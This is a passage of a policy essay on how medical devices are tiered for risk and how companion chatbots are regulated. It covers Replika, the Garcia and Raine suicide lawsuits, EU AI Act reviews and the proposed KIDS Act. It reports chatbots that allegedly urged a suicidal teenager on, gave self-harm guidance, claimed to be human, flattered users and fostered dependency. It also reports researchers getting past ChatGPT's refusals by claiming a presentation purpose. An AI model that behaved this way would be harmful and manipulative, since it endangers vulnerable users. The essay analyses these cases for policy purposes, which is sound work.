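Even if Rogers is right that injuries can fall after a device leaves a stricter tier, strict tiers may still protect patients, although recall figures seem to suggest otherwise. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017. Nine years after reaching the market, 32% of devices with premarket approval had been recalled, compared with 13% of those with 510(k) clearance. For the most serious recalls, the figures were about 6% and 1%.

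Like the recall rates that Kramer and colleagues reviewed, these numbers can't show how a tier affects a device, because devices with premarket approval are usually more dangerous to begin with. They also face more follow-up studies, which can reveal faults that would go unnoticed in a less closely watched product. A better test is to follow the same device type as its tier changes, as Rogers did.

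Mooghali and colleagues point to the intra-aortic balloon pump, which helps a failing heart. It had 18 recalls of the most serious type before FDA moved it to a lower risk class in 2013, and another 69 afterward. The pump reached the market through 510(k) both before and after the move, so looser review can't explain the increase. But the recalls suggest that FDA gave the pump's safety record too little weight when it reclassified the device.

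Rogers's results don't show what happens when a device moves up. He studied only downward moves, and FDA chose those devices because their risks looked manageable. He says his estimates apply to the lower-risk devices within a class. Vaginal mesh, by contrast, moved up because it was hurting women. Taking ventilator tubing out of class II may save money without hurting anyone, but that is no evidence that leaving mesh in class II would have been safe.

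Moving a device up may not have the opposite effects of moving it down, either. New companies can enter over many years after a device moves down, but companies already selling a device may leave at once when it moves up, as most mesh makers did when FDA ordered studies. Patients keep the implants they already have. Rogers's innovation results are a fair warning that a move to class III probably discourages small companies, but they don't show whether the injuries it prevents outweigh that effect.

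### Proposals for scheduled review

FDA has no timetable for checking whether a device is still in the right class. In 2018 Spenser Powell, then a law clerk to a federal judge, argued that this is one reason it moves so few devices up, since manufacturers will never ask. He proposed four changes:

- **Scheduled review.** FDA staff would review each class III device every two years after it reaches the market and each class II device every four, and recommend a move where the evidence supported one. Congress or higher industry fees would pay for it.
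- **A clearer standard.** A device's class would have to match the current medical consensus, and whoever wanted a change would have to show that the consensus had shifted.
- **More weight for expert panels.** If FDA rejected its panel's advice and someone sued, courts would presume that the panel was right unless FDA proved otherwise.
- **A short period for second thoughts.** FDA could withdraw a classification decision during the time allowed for appeals, without the full procedure. This would partly undo the court ruling on the knee mesh.

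The most obvious objection to the timetable is the workload. Sussman and colleagues report more than 6,500 device types, with 9% in class III and 53% in class II. Even if FDA reviewed types rather than individual products, Powell's schedule would require about 1,150 reviews a year. FDA took ten years to settle the last 26 types from before 1976. In October 2026, its device officials were still rebuilding their staff after the previous year's job cuts, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

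Powell's schedule would also leave out class I, where five of the six kinds of device that FDA has moved up since 2013 started. Powell excluded the class because its risks seemed too small, and would have FDA act there only after a significant number of injury reports or other warning signs. But FDA did not propose reclassifying staplers until 2019, after it had received tens of thousands of reports. The most frequent reviews would cover class III devices, which can only move down, so the schedule would probably increase the imbalance.

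A consensus standard might also slow moves into stricter classes, because doctors often disagree until the harm is widespread. In 2008 FDA was still calling mesh complications rare. The presumption in favor of panels would rarely matter, since the panel's advice matched FDA's decision in 25 of the 26 cases that Mooghali and colleagues studied. When it did matter, it could lead to looser regulation. Panels favored class II for breast implants in 1976 and for metal-on-metal hips in 1982, and FDA took the stricter course both times.

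Frequent reviews would also need new evidence. Mooghali and colleagues found that none of the 26 decisions rested on a newly conducted clinical study, although doctors had used many of the devices for decades. They suggested that FDA require follow-up studies when it moves a device with serious recalls to a lower class, and return the device to the higher class if the results are bad or the maker fails to finish the studies. They also suggested that FDA consider moving a class II device to class III once it reaches a set number of serious recalls. That would direct FDA's limited staff to devices with known problems. But companies start most recalls themselves, and a fixed number would give them a reason to avoid further recalls.

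## How companion chatbots came to be lightly regulated, 2016 to 2025

FDA can reclassify only products that it regulates as devices, and it has not regulated companion chatbots whose makers sell them for comfort rather than treatment. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 did place companion chatbots in a risk tier, but the main duty in that tier is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. American and European officials made these choices before anyone had sued over the death of a companion chatbot's user.

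### What the products do

Companion chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. The company gives the model a persona, with a name, a personality and often a face. A San Francisco startup launched Replika in 2017 (Pollina and Coulter, 2023, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*), and its users can set up an avatar as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in 2022, offers chatbots that play fictional people and celebrities, and users can create their own by typing a name and a description.

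The software also stores what users tell it and brings it up later, which makes it seem to know them. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI's maker after her son died, complained to a Senate committee that this memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

Character.AI's developers made its characters type like people. They write "Uhm" and "Heh," stutter to seem nervous, and show typing dots. Garcia alleged that many of them insisted they were real people when asked. The characters are available at any hour. The basic app is free, and users can pay $9.99 a month for faster replies.

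Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a think tank, Goutbeek (2026) explains that developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and that people reward praise and agreement. Agreement is usually just pleasant, but it can be dangerous for someone who has a delusion or is planning suicide.

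*The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, by European Parliament researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026), defines AI companions as chatbots designed for personalized, emotionally engaging conversation. Goutbeek also counts general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them that way. The wider definition matches people's behavior better, since many who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner first used it for work. But that definition is much harder to fit into a law that sorts products by intended use.

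### Wellness products in the United States

In July 2016 FDA published guidance on "general wellness" products, such as fitness trackers. The agency said it would not enforce the medical device rules against low-risk products sold only for general wellness, which included relaxation, stress management and self-esteem. It judged risk by asking whether a product entered the body or used something like a laser or radiation. That December, Congress removed software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided the software was unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

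The risk test suited the products FDA had in mind, such as step counters, which can't do much harm unless something physical goes wrong. A chatbot also passes the test easily, because any harm it does comes through conversation rather than a physical fault.

Luka, the company behind Replika, advertised it as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety, manage stress and look for love. FDA's guidance said that a claim to treat an anxiety disorder would fall outside the wellness policy. Luka's claim to calm anxiety was similar to a treatment claim but not clearly one.

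As with e-cigarettes, chatbot companies had a harder time if they claimed a medical benefit. Woebot Health, whose chatbot taught exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements. By that November, FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none for a mental health condition, according to the law firm BakerHostetler's summary, *FDA Seeks Guidance From The Digital Health Advisory Committee On AI* (2025).

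On November 6, 2025, FDA asked outside advisers about AI mental health products. The advisers thought it was getting harder to tell wellness apps from medical devices, and they urged the agency to regulate products sold directly to consumers. At the meeting, FDA still said it would not enforce device rules against low-risk software, such as an app that offers an anxious patient a "Skill of the Day."

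### A duty to disclose in the European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the high-risk list in Annex III covered decisions that companion chatbots do not make, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. The drafters worried mainly that chatbots would deceive people, and reasoned that people who knew they were dealing with a machine could choose whether to continue.

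Telling users that they are talking to a machine works well for a customer-service bot that a caller might mistake for an employee. It does less for companion chatbots, because most users already know. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The Act also does not require disclosure when it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with a machine.

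In 2019, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, its expert group on AI ethics warned that systems simulating social relationships could affect people's attachments and mental health. The Commission's example of a manipulative system that the Act would ban was a talking toy that encouraged children to behave dangerously. But the ban covers only severe cases. A chatbot that fell outside the ban and was not used for a purpose listed in Annex III only had to disclose that users were talking to an AI.

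The European Parliament settled its position in June 2023, four months after Italy acted against Replika. By then ChatGPT had drawn attention to the large models behind such products, and lawmakers wrote new duties for the companies that make those models but did not add companionship to Annex III. The Commission can add a use to that list only within the eight existing areas, which limited what its 2026 review could do.

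Parliament gave its final approval on March 13, 2024, two weeks after the death of Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager. His mother, Megan Garcia, did not sue until October, so lawmakers could not have known about the case.

### Replika and the Italian regulator

The earliest official warning about the danger to users seems to have come from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. Journalists had tested Replika and reported that it gave children unsuitable answers. On February 2, 2023, the Garante issued an emergency order telling Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' personal data (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023).

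The Garante had found that Replika asked only for a name, an email address and a gender at sign-up, and did not block users who then said they were children. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while its own terms barred only children under 13 and required a parent's permission for other minors. The regulator also thought that Replika's promises to improve users' mood could increase the risk to vulnerable people. Those same promises made Replika look like a harmless wellness product in the United States.

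Italy used the EU's data protection law, which does not sort chatbots into risk tiers. It argued in part that Italian children can't make a contract for such a service, so Luka could not rely on a contract to justify using their data. This was an indirect way to deal with an emotional risk, but the order took effect as soon as Luka received it, whereas even the FDA's unopposed move of surgical staplers into a stricter risk category took years.

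Luka blocked access to Replika from Italy and removed its erotic role-play. According to Goutbeek, users described something like losing a partner. Luka later told the Garante that users active on February 1, 2023 could still have sexual conversations but new users could not. A sudden restriction can hurt people who are already attached to a product. Patients similarly feared losing their hydrocodone refills.

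On June 22, 2023 the Garante suspended its order on several conditions, which it set out in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the final decision in the case. Luka had to:

- show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they signed up
- put an age check on every registration page
- stop children it had turned away from trying again with a different birth date
- let users report inappropriate answers

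Luka responded to the third condition with a 24-hour lockout. It also told the regulator that Replika would ask users to confirm their age again if they said in conversation that they were minors.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. Announcing the fine that May, it said Replika's new age check still had several defects. It also opened an inquiry into how Luka had trained the model. Luka appealed. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's separate order against OpenAI because the regulator lacked jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Luka might try a similar argument, since it told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands.

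### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. His mother's complaint describes what followed. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He quit the junior varsity basketball team and spent more time alone. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. On February 28, 2024, he wrote to one of the characters that he could "come home" right then, and the reply urged him to. He died by suicide moments later.

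That October Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that in 2021 Google had cited its safety policies in refusing to release an earlier chatbot the founders had worked on there. Google later paid $2.7 billion for a license to Character's technology and rehired both men.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando had to decide whether the claims could go forward, assuming for that purpose that Garcia's allegations were true. Florida holds sellers strictly liable only for defective products, and the company argued that its app was a service. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas or words as products, so people who blamed violent crimes on a video game could not sue its maker for a defective product.

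Conway ruled on May 21, 2025 that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app's design, as opposed to what the characters wrote. The defects Garcia alleged included the lack of an age check, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to screen out indecent content. A Florida court had similarly counted Lyft's app as a product when an injured man alleged that its design had distracted a driver.

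The distinction may be hard to apply. Giving a character human mannerisms is a design choice, but users experience them as words, so a company could argue that almost any complaint about a chatbot is really about what the chatbot wrote.

Character Technologies also claimed First Amendment protection. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point in the case. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticizes her analysis as cursory in its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The criticism is fair given how important the question is, though she left the question open for later. She let most of the claims proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

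Light regulation left the companies more exposed in court because, like the makers of vaginal mesh, they had no premarket approval to use as a defense.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposes strict liability for AI because courts see the injured person but not the much larger number of people who benefit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). His argument is stronger against liability for every bad answer than against a claim about a missing age check, which a company can add without taking the chatbot away from adults.

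A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that all the defendants had agreed to settle. They also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The documents did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). By then Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. The settlement came before any jury had weighed the evidence, and Conway's ruling does not bind other judges.

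### The Raine case

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), makes seven claims, including defective design and failure to warn. They alleged that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in conversations with Adam and had given him guidance on methods. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

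OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' counts could be accurate, since months of conversation could include a hundred referrals and a lot of harmful material. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

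On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) joined the Raines' case with eleven others against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection. Seven of the other families and users had described ChatGPT much as Garcia described Character.AI, citing its memory, human mannerisms and constant availability. In August a judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By mid-October nine states had also sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

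### Trials of loneliness and dependence

Short conversations with a chatbot seem to relieve loneliness. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues randomly assigned people to 15-minute activities. Talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. But a 15-minute experiment is weak evidence about the effect of months of use.

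A longer trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers. They gave 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either four weeks' access or a place on a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for those who used Therabot, much more than for those on the waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, though, and the researchers monitored the conversations for safety, which nobody does for a teenager talking to Character.AI.

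Two larger trials of ordinary chatbot use had less encouraging results. In one, MIT and OpenAI researchers had 981 adults use versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have chatted more.

The second trial avoided part of that problem by assigning how often people used the chatbot. According to Goutbeek, it had 3,532 participants, and those who talked to a more relationship-oriented AI became more attached to it. People assigned to more frequent use wanted to use the AI more, but their well-being did not measurably improve. This is the best evidence that a chatbot's design can create attachment, though it does not show that the attachment made people worse off.

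The participants in the MIT trial used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, while the average Character.AI user spends 93, according to a figure Goutbeek cites. If harm comes mainly from heavy use, trials like this one would probably miss it. The participants in these trials were also adults, so the results provide little evidence about 14-year-olds.

### Crisis responses and use by minors

Audits of how chatbots respond to people in crisis give different results depending on how long the conversation lasts. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous, but all three chatbots answered intermediate-risk questions inconsistently.

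Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, posed as 13-year-olds in conversations with ChatGPT. They got advice on self-harm within two minutes and a suicide plan and note after 65 minutes. They were trying to get harmful answers, and sometimes got past a refusal by saying the information was for a presentation. Their test shows that ChatGPT could produce such material for an apparent child, but it didn't measure how often real children received it.

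Researchers at MIT simulated crises based on reported real cases and tested several models on them. The share of responses that made the simulated person's condition worse varied a lot between models. Goutbeek concludes from this and similar work that harm depends more on design than on the underlying technology. This variation suggests that companies could make their chatbots safer. However, the simulations only show what a model writes, and the researchers had to assume how a real person would react.

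Minors use these products widely. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Most users still spent more time with real friends. The Center for Democracy and Technology found that 42% of high school students said they or a friend had used AI as a friend in the past school year, and 19% said they or a friend had used it as a romantic partner. Those figures overstate the share of students who do so themselves, because several classmates may be thinking of the same person.

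### Did chatbots cause the deaths?

Nobody has shown that companion chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. Suicide usually has several causes, unlike mesh erosion, and both Setzer and Raine had other risk factors. A court can examine the messages and find that a chatbot contributed to one death, but that finding would not show how common such deaths are.

Some users of any product as popular as ChatGPT will die by suicide whether or not the product has any effect, which makes individual cases hard to interpret. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.15%, discuss suicide with ChatGPT in a given week, according to JURIST. By comparison, about 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a year.

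Some people say a chatbot kept them alive. Bethanie Maples of Stanford and her colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These accounts deserve some weight, but the survey could not include anyone who had died and was unlikely to include people who had quit because the app made them feel worse.

A trial could not realistically settle whether companion chatbots raise teenagers' risk of suicide. About 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. Even if a chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would have to follow about 235,000 teenagers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning teenagers to a product suspected of doubling their risk would also be unethical.

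Researchers could learn more by comparing chatbot conversations with medical and death records, but the companies hold the conversations. Neither FDA's wellness policy nor the AI Act's disclosure duty requires companies to report a user's death. Doctors can't supply this information if they don't ask about chatbots, and Setzer's therapist did not know he was using one.

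## The European Union's response to companion chatbots, 2025 to 2026

In May 2026 the European Commission decided against moving companion chatbots into the AI Act's high-risk tier. In September it proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would restrict how chatbots behave with children, and in November the Digital Fairness Act, which would also protect adults. Neither proposal is law yet. The Commission probably turned to new laws in part because the AI Act gives it no power to move most companion chatbots into the high-risk tier on its own.

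### The power to add high-risk uses

Annex III of the AI Act sorts high-risk uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use by delegated act, a measure the Commission writes itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The new use must fall inside one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

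The European Commission judges the risk by what the system is for, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it handles and how much harm it has done or could do. Novelty and public concern are not enough, according to the Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the list.

Most companion chatbots fall outside all eight areas because they don't decide things like who gets a loan or a university place. The closest area is biometrics, which includes emotion recognition, but the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings from biometric data such as a face or a voice. A companion that infers sadness from a user's voice could therefore already be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed words is not.

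Even if a companion chatbot did fit an Annex III area, the Commission would have trouble comparing its risk with the risks of the uses already listed. Most of those uses hurt people through a wrong or unfair decision, such as rejecting a good job applicant. A companion chatbot is more likely to hurt someone through months of conversation. When the DEA wanted to move hydrocodone to a stricter schedule, it could compare emergency visits involving hydrocodone with those involving oxycodone. Annex III lists no use that similar to a companion chatbot.

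Parliament and the Council could add a ninth area by passing a law. Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to check the listed uses every year, but it doesn't have to review the areas until August 2, 2028. Changing the list of prohibited practices also requires legislation.

### The first annual review

The Commission published its review on May 20, 2026, after consulting national governments, inviting public comments and searching a database of AI incidents.

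One government asked whether the high-risk category should include self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support but whose makers present them as wellbeing tools. Many governments said at meetings that they saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought it was too early to change it, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and the Commission had not published its guidelines on which systems the duties covered.

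The Commission replied that European device law already covers a chatbot that meets the definition of a medical device, and that the most harmful of the others might break the AI Act's ban on manipulation. It acknowledged that most of the rest fitted none of the uses the Act lists. It thought telling users they were talking to a machine might reduce some of the risk, and said it would see how these rules worked in practice before considering any change.

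The reply about medical devices leaves a large gap, because a maker can usually stay out of device law by avoiding claims about treatment, as Replika's maker did in the United States. Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in an Italian law journal, call the legal status of AI companions uncertain and argue for a "functional approach" to classifying them. Regulators would then give more weight to what a chatbot does for its users and less to what its maker claims.

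The public consultation ran from June 6 to July 18, 2025, and drew 547 responses. About a fifth suggested changing the Annex III list, and AI companions and mental-support chatbots came up repeatedly. The other four-fifths are weak evidence of support for the list, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with it. Companies and associations sent 243 of the responses, and consumer organizations sent five.

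The incidents came mainly from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) database that uses AI to collect reports, mostly from the news. It held 3,791 incidents from January 1, 2024 to May 31, 2025. Almost half involved matters outside the AI Act or already covered by other European laws, such as copyright disputes. The Commission looked closely at the roughly 1,100 (about 30%) that seemed to involve either a prohibited practice or one of the eight areas.

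That sorting made companion chatbots easy to overlook. A death linked to a chatbot fits none of the eight areas, so it could get a close look only as a possible case of prohibited manipulation. The Commission's descriptions of the incidents mention facial recognition, hiring software, scams and political disinformation, but not companion chatbots. News reports are also a poor substitute for the injury reports that American device makers must file, though no regulator was collecting anything better.

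The Commission set the cutoff for incidents almost a year before it published the review, to leave time for the analysis. By the cutoff, Garcia had sued Character.AI's maker, but the Raines had not yet sued OpenAI, and OpenAI had not yet disclosed how many of its users discuss suicide with ChatGPT. Some delay is normal in a review of this size, but much of the public evidence about chatbots and suicide appeared between the cutoff and publication.

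The Commission decided to monitor companion chatbots "in the coming years" and to amend nothing. It had a good general reason to wait, since officials could not enforce even the Act's prohibitions until August 2026, and it makes little sense to rewrite the high-risk list before anyone has used it. That reason is weaker for companion chatbots because they aren't on the list. Regulators will learn a lot about hiring software by enforcing the rules on it, but very little about companions. They may learn something from enforcing the ban on manipulation, if anyone brings a case about a chatbot.

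Six days after the review, Negreiro and Anaç reported for Parliament's research service that the EU still had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The Commission's next annual assessment is due in 2026.

### A ban on sexual deepfake tools

The review treated tools that make non-consensual sexual images of real people, including children, differently from other products. The incident search had found many reports of these tools, and the Commission concluded that the Act's ban on manipulation did not cover them because they don't manipulate the victim into doing anything.

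A bill to amend the AI Act was already before Parliament and the Council. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, and the proposal didn't mention "nudifying" tools. In February 2026 the children's rights network Eurochild (2026) and the 5Rights Foundation criticized this omission in an open letter. Lawmakers added a ban and adopted the regulation on July 8, less than eight months after the Commission's proposal. It entered into force on July 27. The tools were prohibited without first being classified as high-risk.

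Companion chatbots were a harder case than deepfake tools. A single fake image is enough to show the harm, but the harm from a companion may build up over months and may have other causes. Many people also value their companions, while few would publicly defend a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers. Lawmakers could also add the deepfake ban to a bill already in progress, much as Congress had used a broader law in 2012 to advance the hydrocodone review.

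The wording of the ban on AI tools that make fake nudes could also be useful for regulating companion chatbots. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies to tools intended for this purpose. It also applies to tools whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the maker has not taken adequate steps to prevent them. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by describing its product as a general image editor. Lawmakers could write a similar test for a general assistant that many people foreseeably use as a friend, but they would first have to define the harmful outcome, and emotional dependency is much harder to define than a fake nude.

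The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission had argued that the technical standards and other support companies needed were not ready, according to its help desk for the Act. The EU had put off its 2017 device rules several times for similar reasons.

Eurochild and 5Rights wanted to keep the original date for any system likely to affect children. Eurochild's *Children's Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* warned that any delay would leave children exposed for longer, and said that more than 80 organizations and individuals had signed the two groups' letter. The delay made little direct difference to companion chatbots, since most were not high-risk. But the Commission had said it would be easier to find gaps in Annex III once it had practical experience of the high-risk rules, and that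 experience will now start 16 months later.

### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on September 17, 2026, three years and seven months after the Garante's emergency order against Replika. The act's best-known rule would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on social networks and video-sharing platforms (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*).

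Chatbots nearly got an age limit as well. In October 2025, a European Parliament committee voted for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, unless parents consent (MLex, *EU Parliament wants EU-wide age limit of 16 for social media*, 2025). Days before the proposal, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* described a draft, first reported by Reuters, that extended the under-15 limits to chatbots. The final proposal instead regulates how chatbots are designed.

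The rules are in Article 14, which Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains in detail. They would apply to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to:

- avoid features and behaviors that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- stop their chatbots, by default, from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it
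- assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and keep monitoring them afterwards

A social network, video platform or game with a built-in chatbot could not switch the chatbot on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

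As Congress did with tobacco products in 2009, the Commission left the existing tiers alone and in effect proposed a new one, based on the user's age. The new tier would avoid much of the trouble with classifying products by intended use, since the same duties would apply to general assistants and dedicated companions. Sewell Setzer used a companion app and Adam Raine used ChatGPT, and Article 14 would cover both kinds of product, though it would not protect adults.

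Micro and small companies would not have to monitor risks after release. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Startups may need the relief, but a company with very few employees can reach many teenagers with a companion app, so the exemption could cover products that need monitoring.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

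The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add new rules for online services. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit any business from designing an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms.

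The proposal would also protect consumers whose judgment is impaired by a serious misfortune or circumstance, which could include someone who turns to a companion chatbot after a death in the family. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the Union.

Article 10 would come with a list of banned designs, which the Commission could add to by delegated act. This would give the Commission much more freedom than the AI Act does, because a new entry would not have to fit one of eight areas. If researchers showed that companions keep users talking by pretending to be hurt when they try to leave, the Commission might be able to ban the tactic without waiting for a new law. Companies would probably challenge such a ban. The EU's treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and according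 to the blog, a dispute is likely over whether a new prohibition counts as essential.

The Act's focus on consumers' economic behavior could limit its use against companion chatbots. Pressing a user to pay for a subscription to keep a virtual partner clearly involves a purchase, but it is less clear whether a free chatbot that leaves someone dependent, without selling them anything, would break the rule.

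| | AI Act | KIDS Act | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Everyone | Minors | Consumers of any age |
| Main duties for a companion chatbot | Tell users it is a machine; avoid seriously harmful manipulation | Avoid creating dependency; limit memory; assess risks | Avoid deceptive or manipulative design |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 | Proposed | Proposed; would apply 12 months after entering into force |

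### Attachment, dependency and memory

Roeingh objects to Article 14 mainly because it gives companies no way to tell when a child's attachment becomes a dependency. A child may confide in a chatbot and come back to it every day without obvious harm. A single message saying that the chatbot missed the child looks innocent, and harm may appear only after months of such messages. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

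Companies could measure some of this by comparing how attached people become to different versions of a chatbot, as the trial of 3,532 adults did. But an experiment to find out which version makes children dependent would be hard to justify. Regulators may have to settle for banning the most obvious tactics. Roeingh mentions chatbots that act upset when a child leaves, present themselves as irreplaceable or draw the child away from other people. Banning these would be much easier to enforce than a general ban on dependency.

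Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't mention how companies train their models, although training is what makes many chatbots so agreeable. But the article covers a system's behavior as well as its design features, so a company would presumably be responsible for a clingy chatbot whichever stage of development made it that way.

The memory rule involves a more difficult trade-off. Memory strengthens a child's attachment and builds up a store of sensitive information. Without memory, however, a chatbot could miss the danger today if a child mentioned suicide last night. The proposal addresses this with a safety exception, but to use it, a company would have to keep at least some record of past conversations and decide which parts bear on safety. The company would therefore still hold some of the most sensitive things a child has told the chatbot.

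The rule would also make chatbots less useful for ordinary purposes. A 17-year-old studying for exams with a general assistant would have to explain each time what the last session covered. Roeingh describes the limit as applying by default. If that means a teenager or parent could turn memory back on, the rule would cause less inconvenience but also provide less protection.

### Is it a job for parents?

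Some critics think governments should leave most of this to families. Before the KIDS Act appeared, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that parents should be the first to respond to children's heavy use of chatbots and attachment to them. It said parental controls can allow for differences between families better than a ban or a sweeping age limit.

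This is a fair argument against the age limit in the September draft, which would have kept a careful 14-year-old from using a homework assistant. It works less well against Article 14, which leaves children free to use chatbots. It also assumes that parents know what their children are doing. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children in that age group who used AI, 14% said they confided in it. The youngest group must have been a small part of the sample and children may exaggerate, but a gap that wide suggests many parents would not know there was any AI use to control.

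Others worry about Europe's position in AI. Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) raised the question the day after the proposal. The duties would apply both to European companies and to American companies serving European children, so they would not in themselves favor foreign competitors. They could still lead some companies to release features later in Europe, or not at all.

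### Overlaps and gaps

*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the KIDS Act as an addition to an already dense set of laws. Since 2024, the DSA has required platforms open to minors to protect their privacy and safety, and the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on that duty in 2025. The Digital Fairness Act would also cover many of the same design practices.

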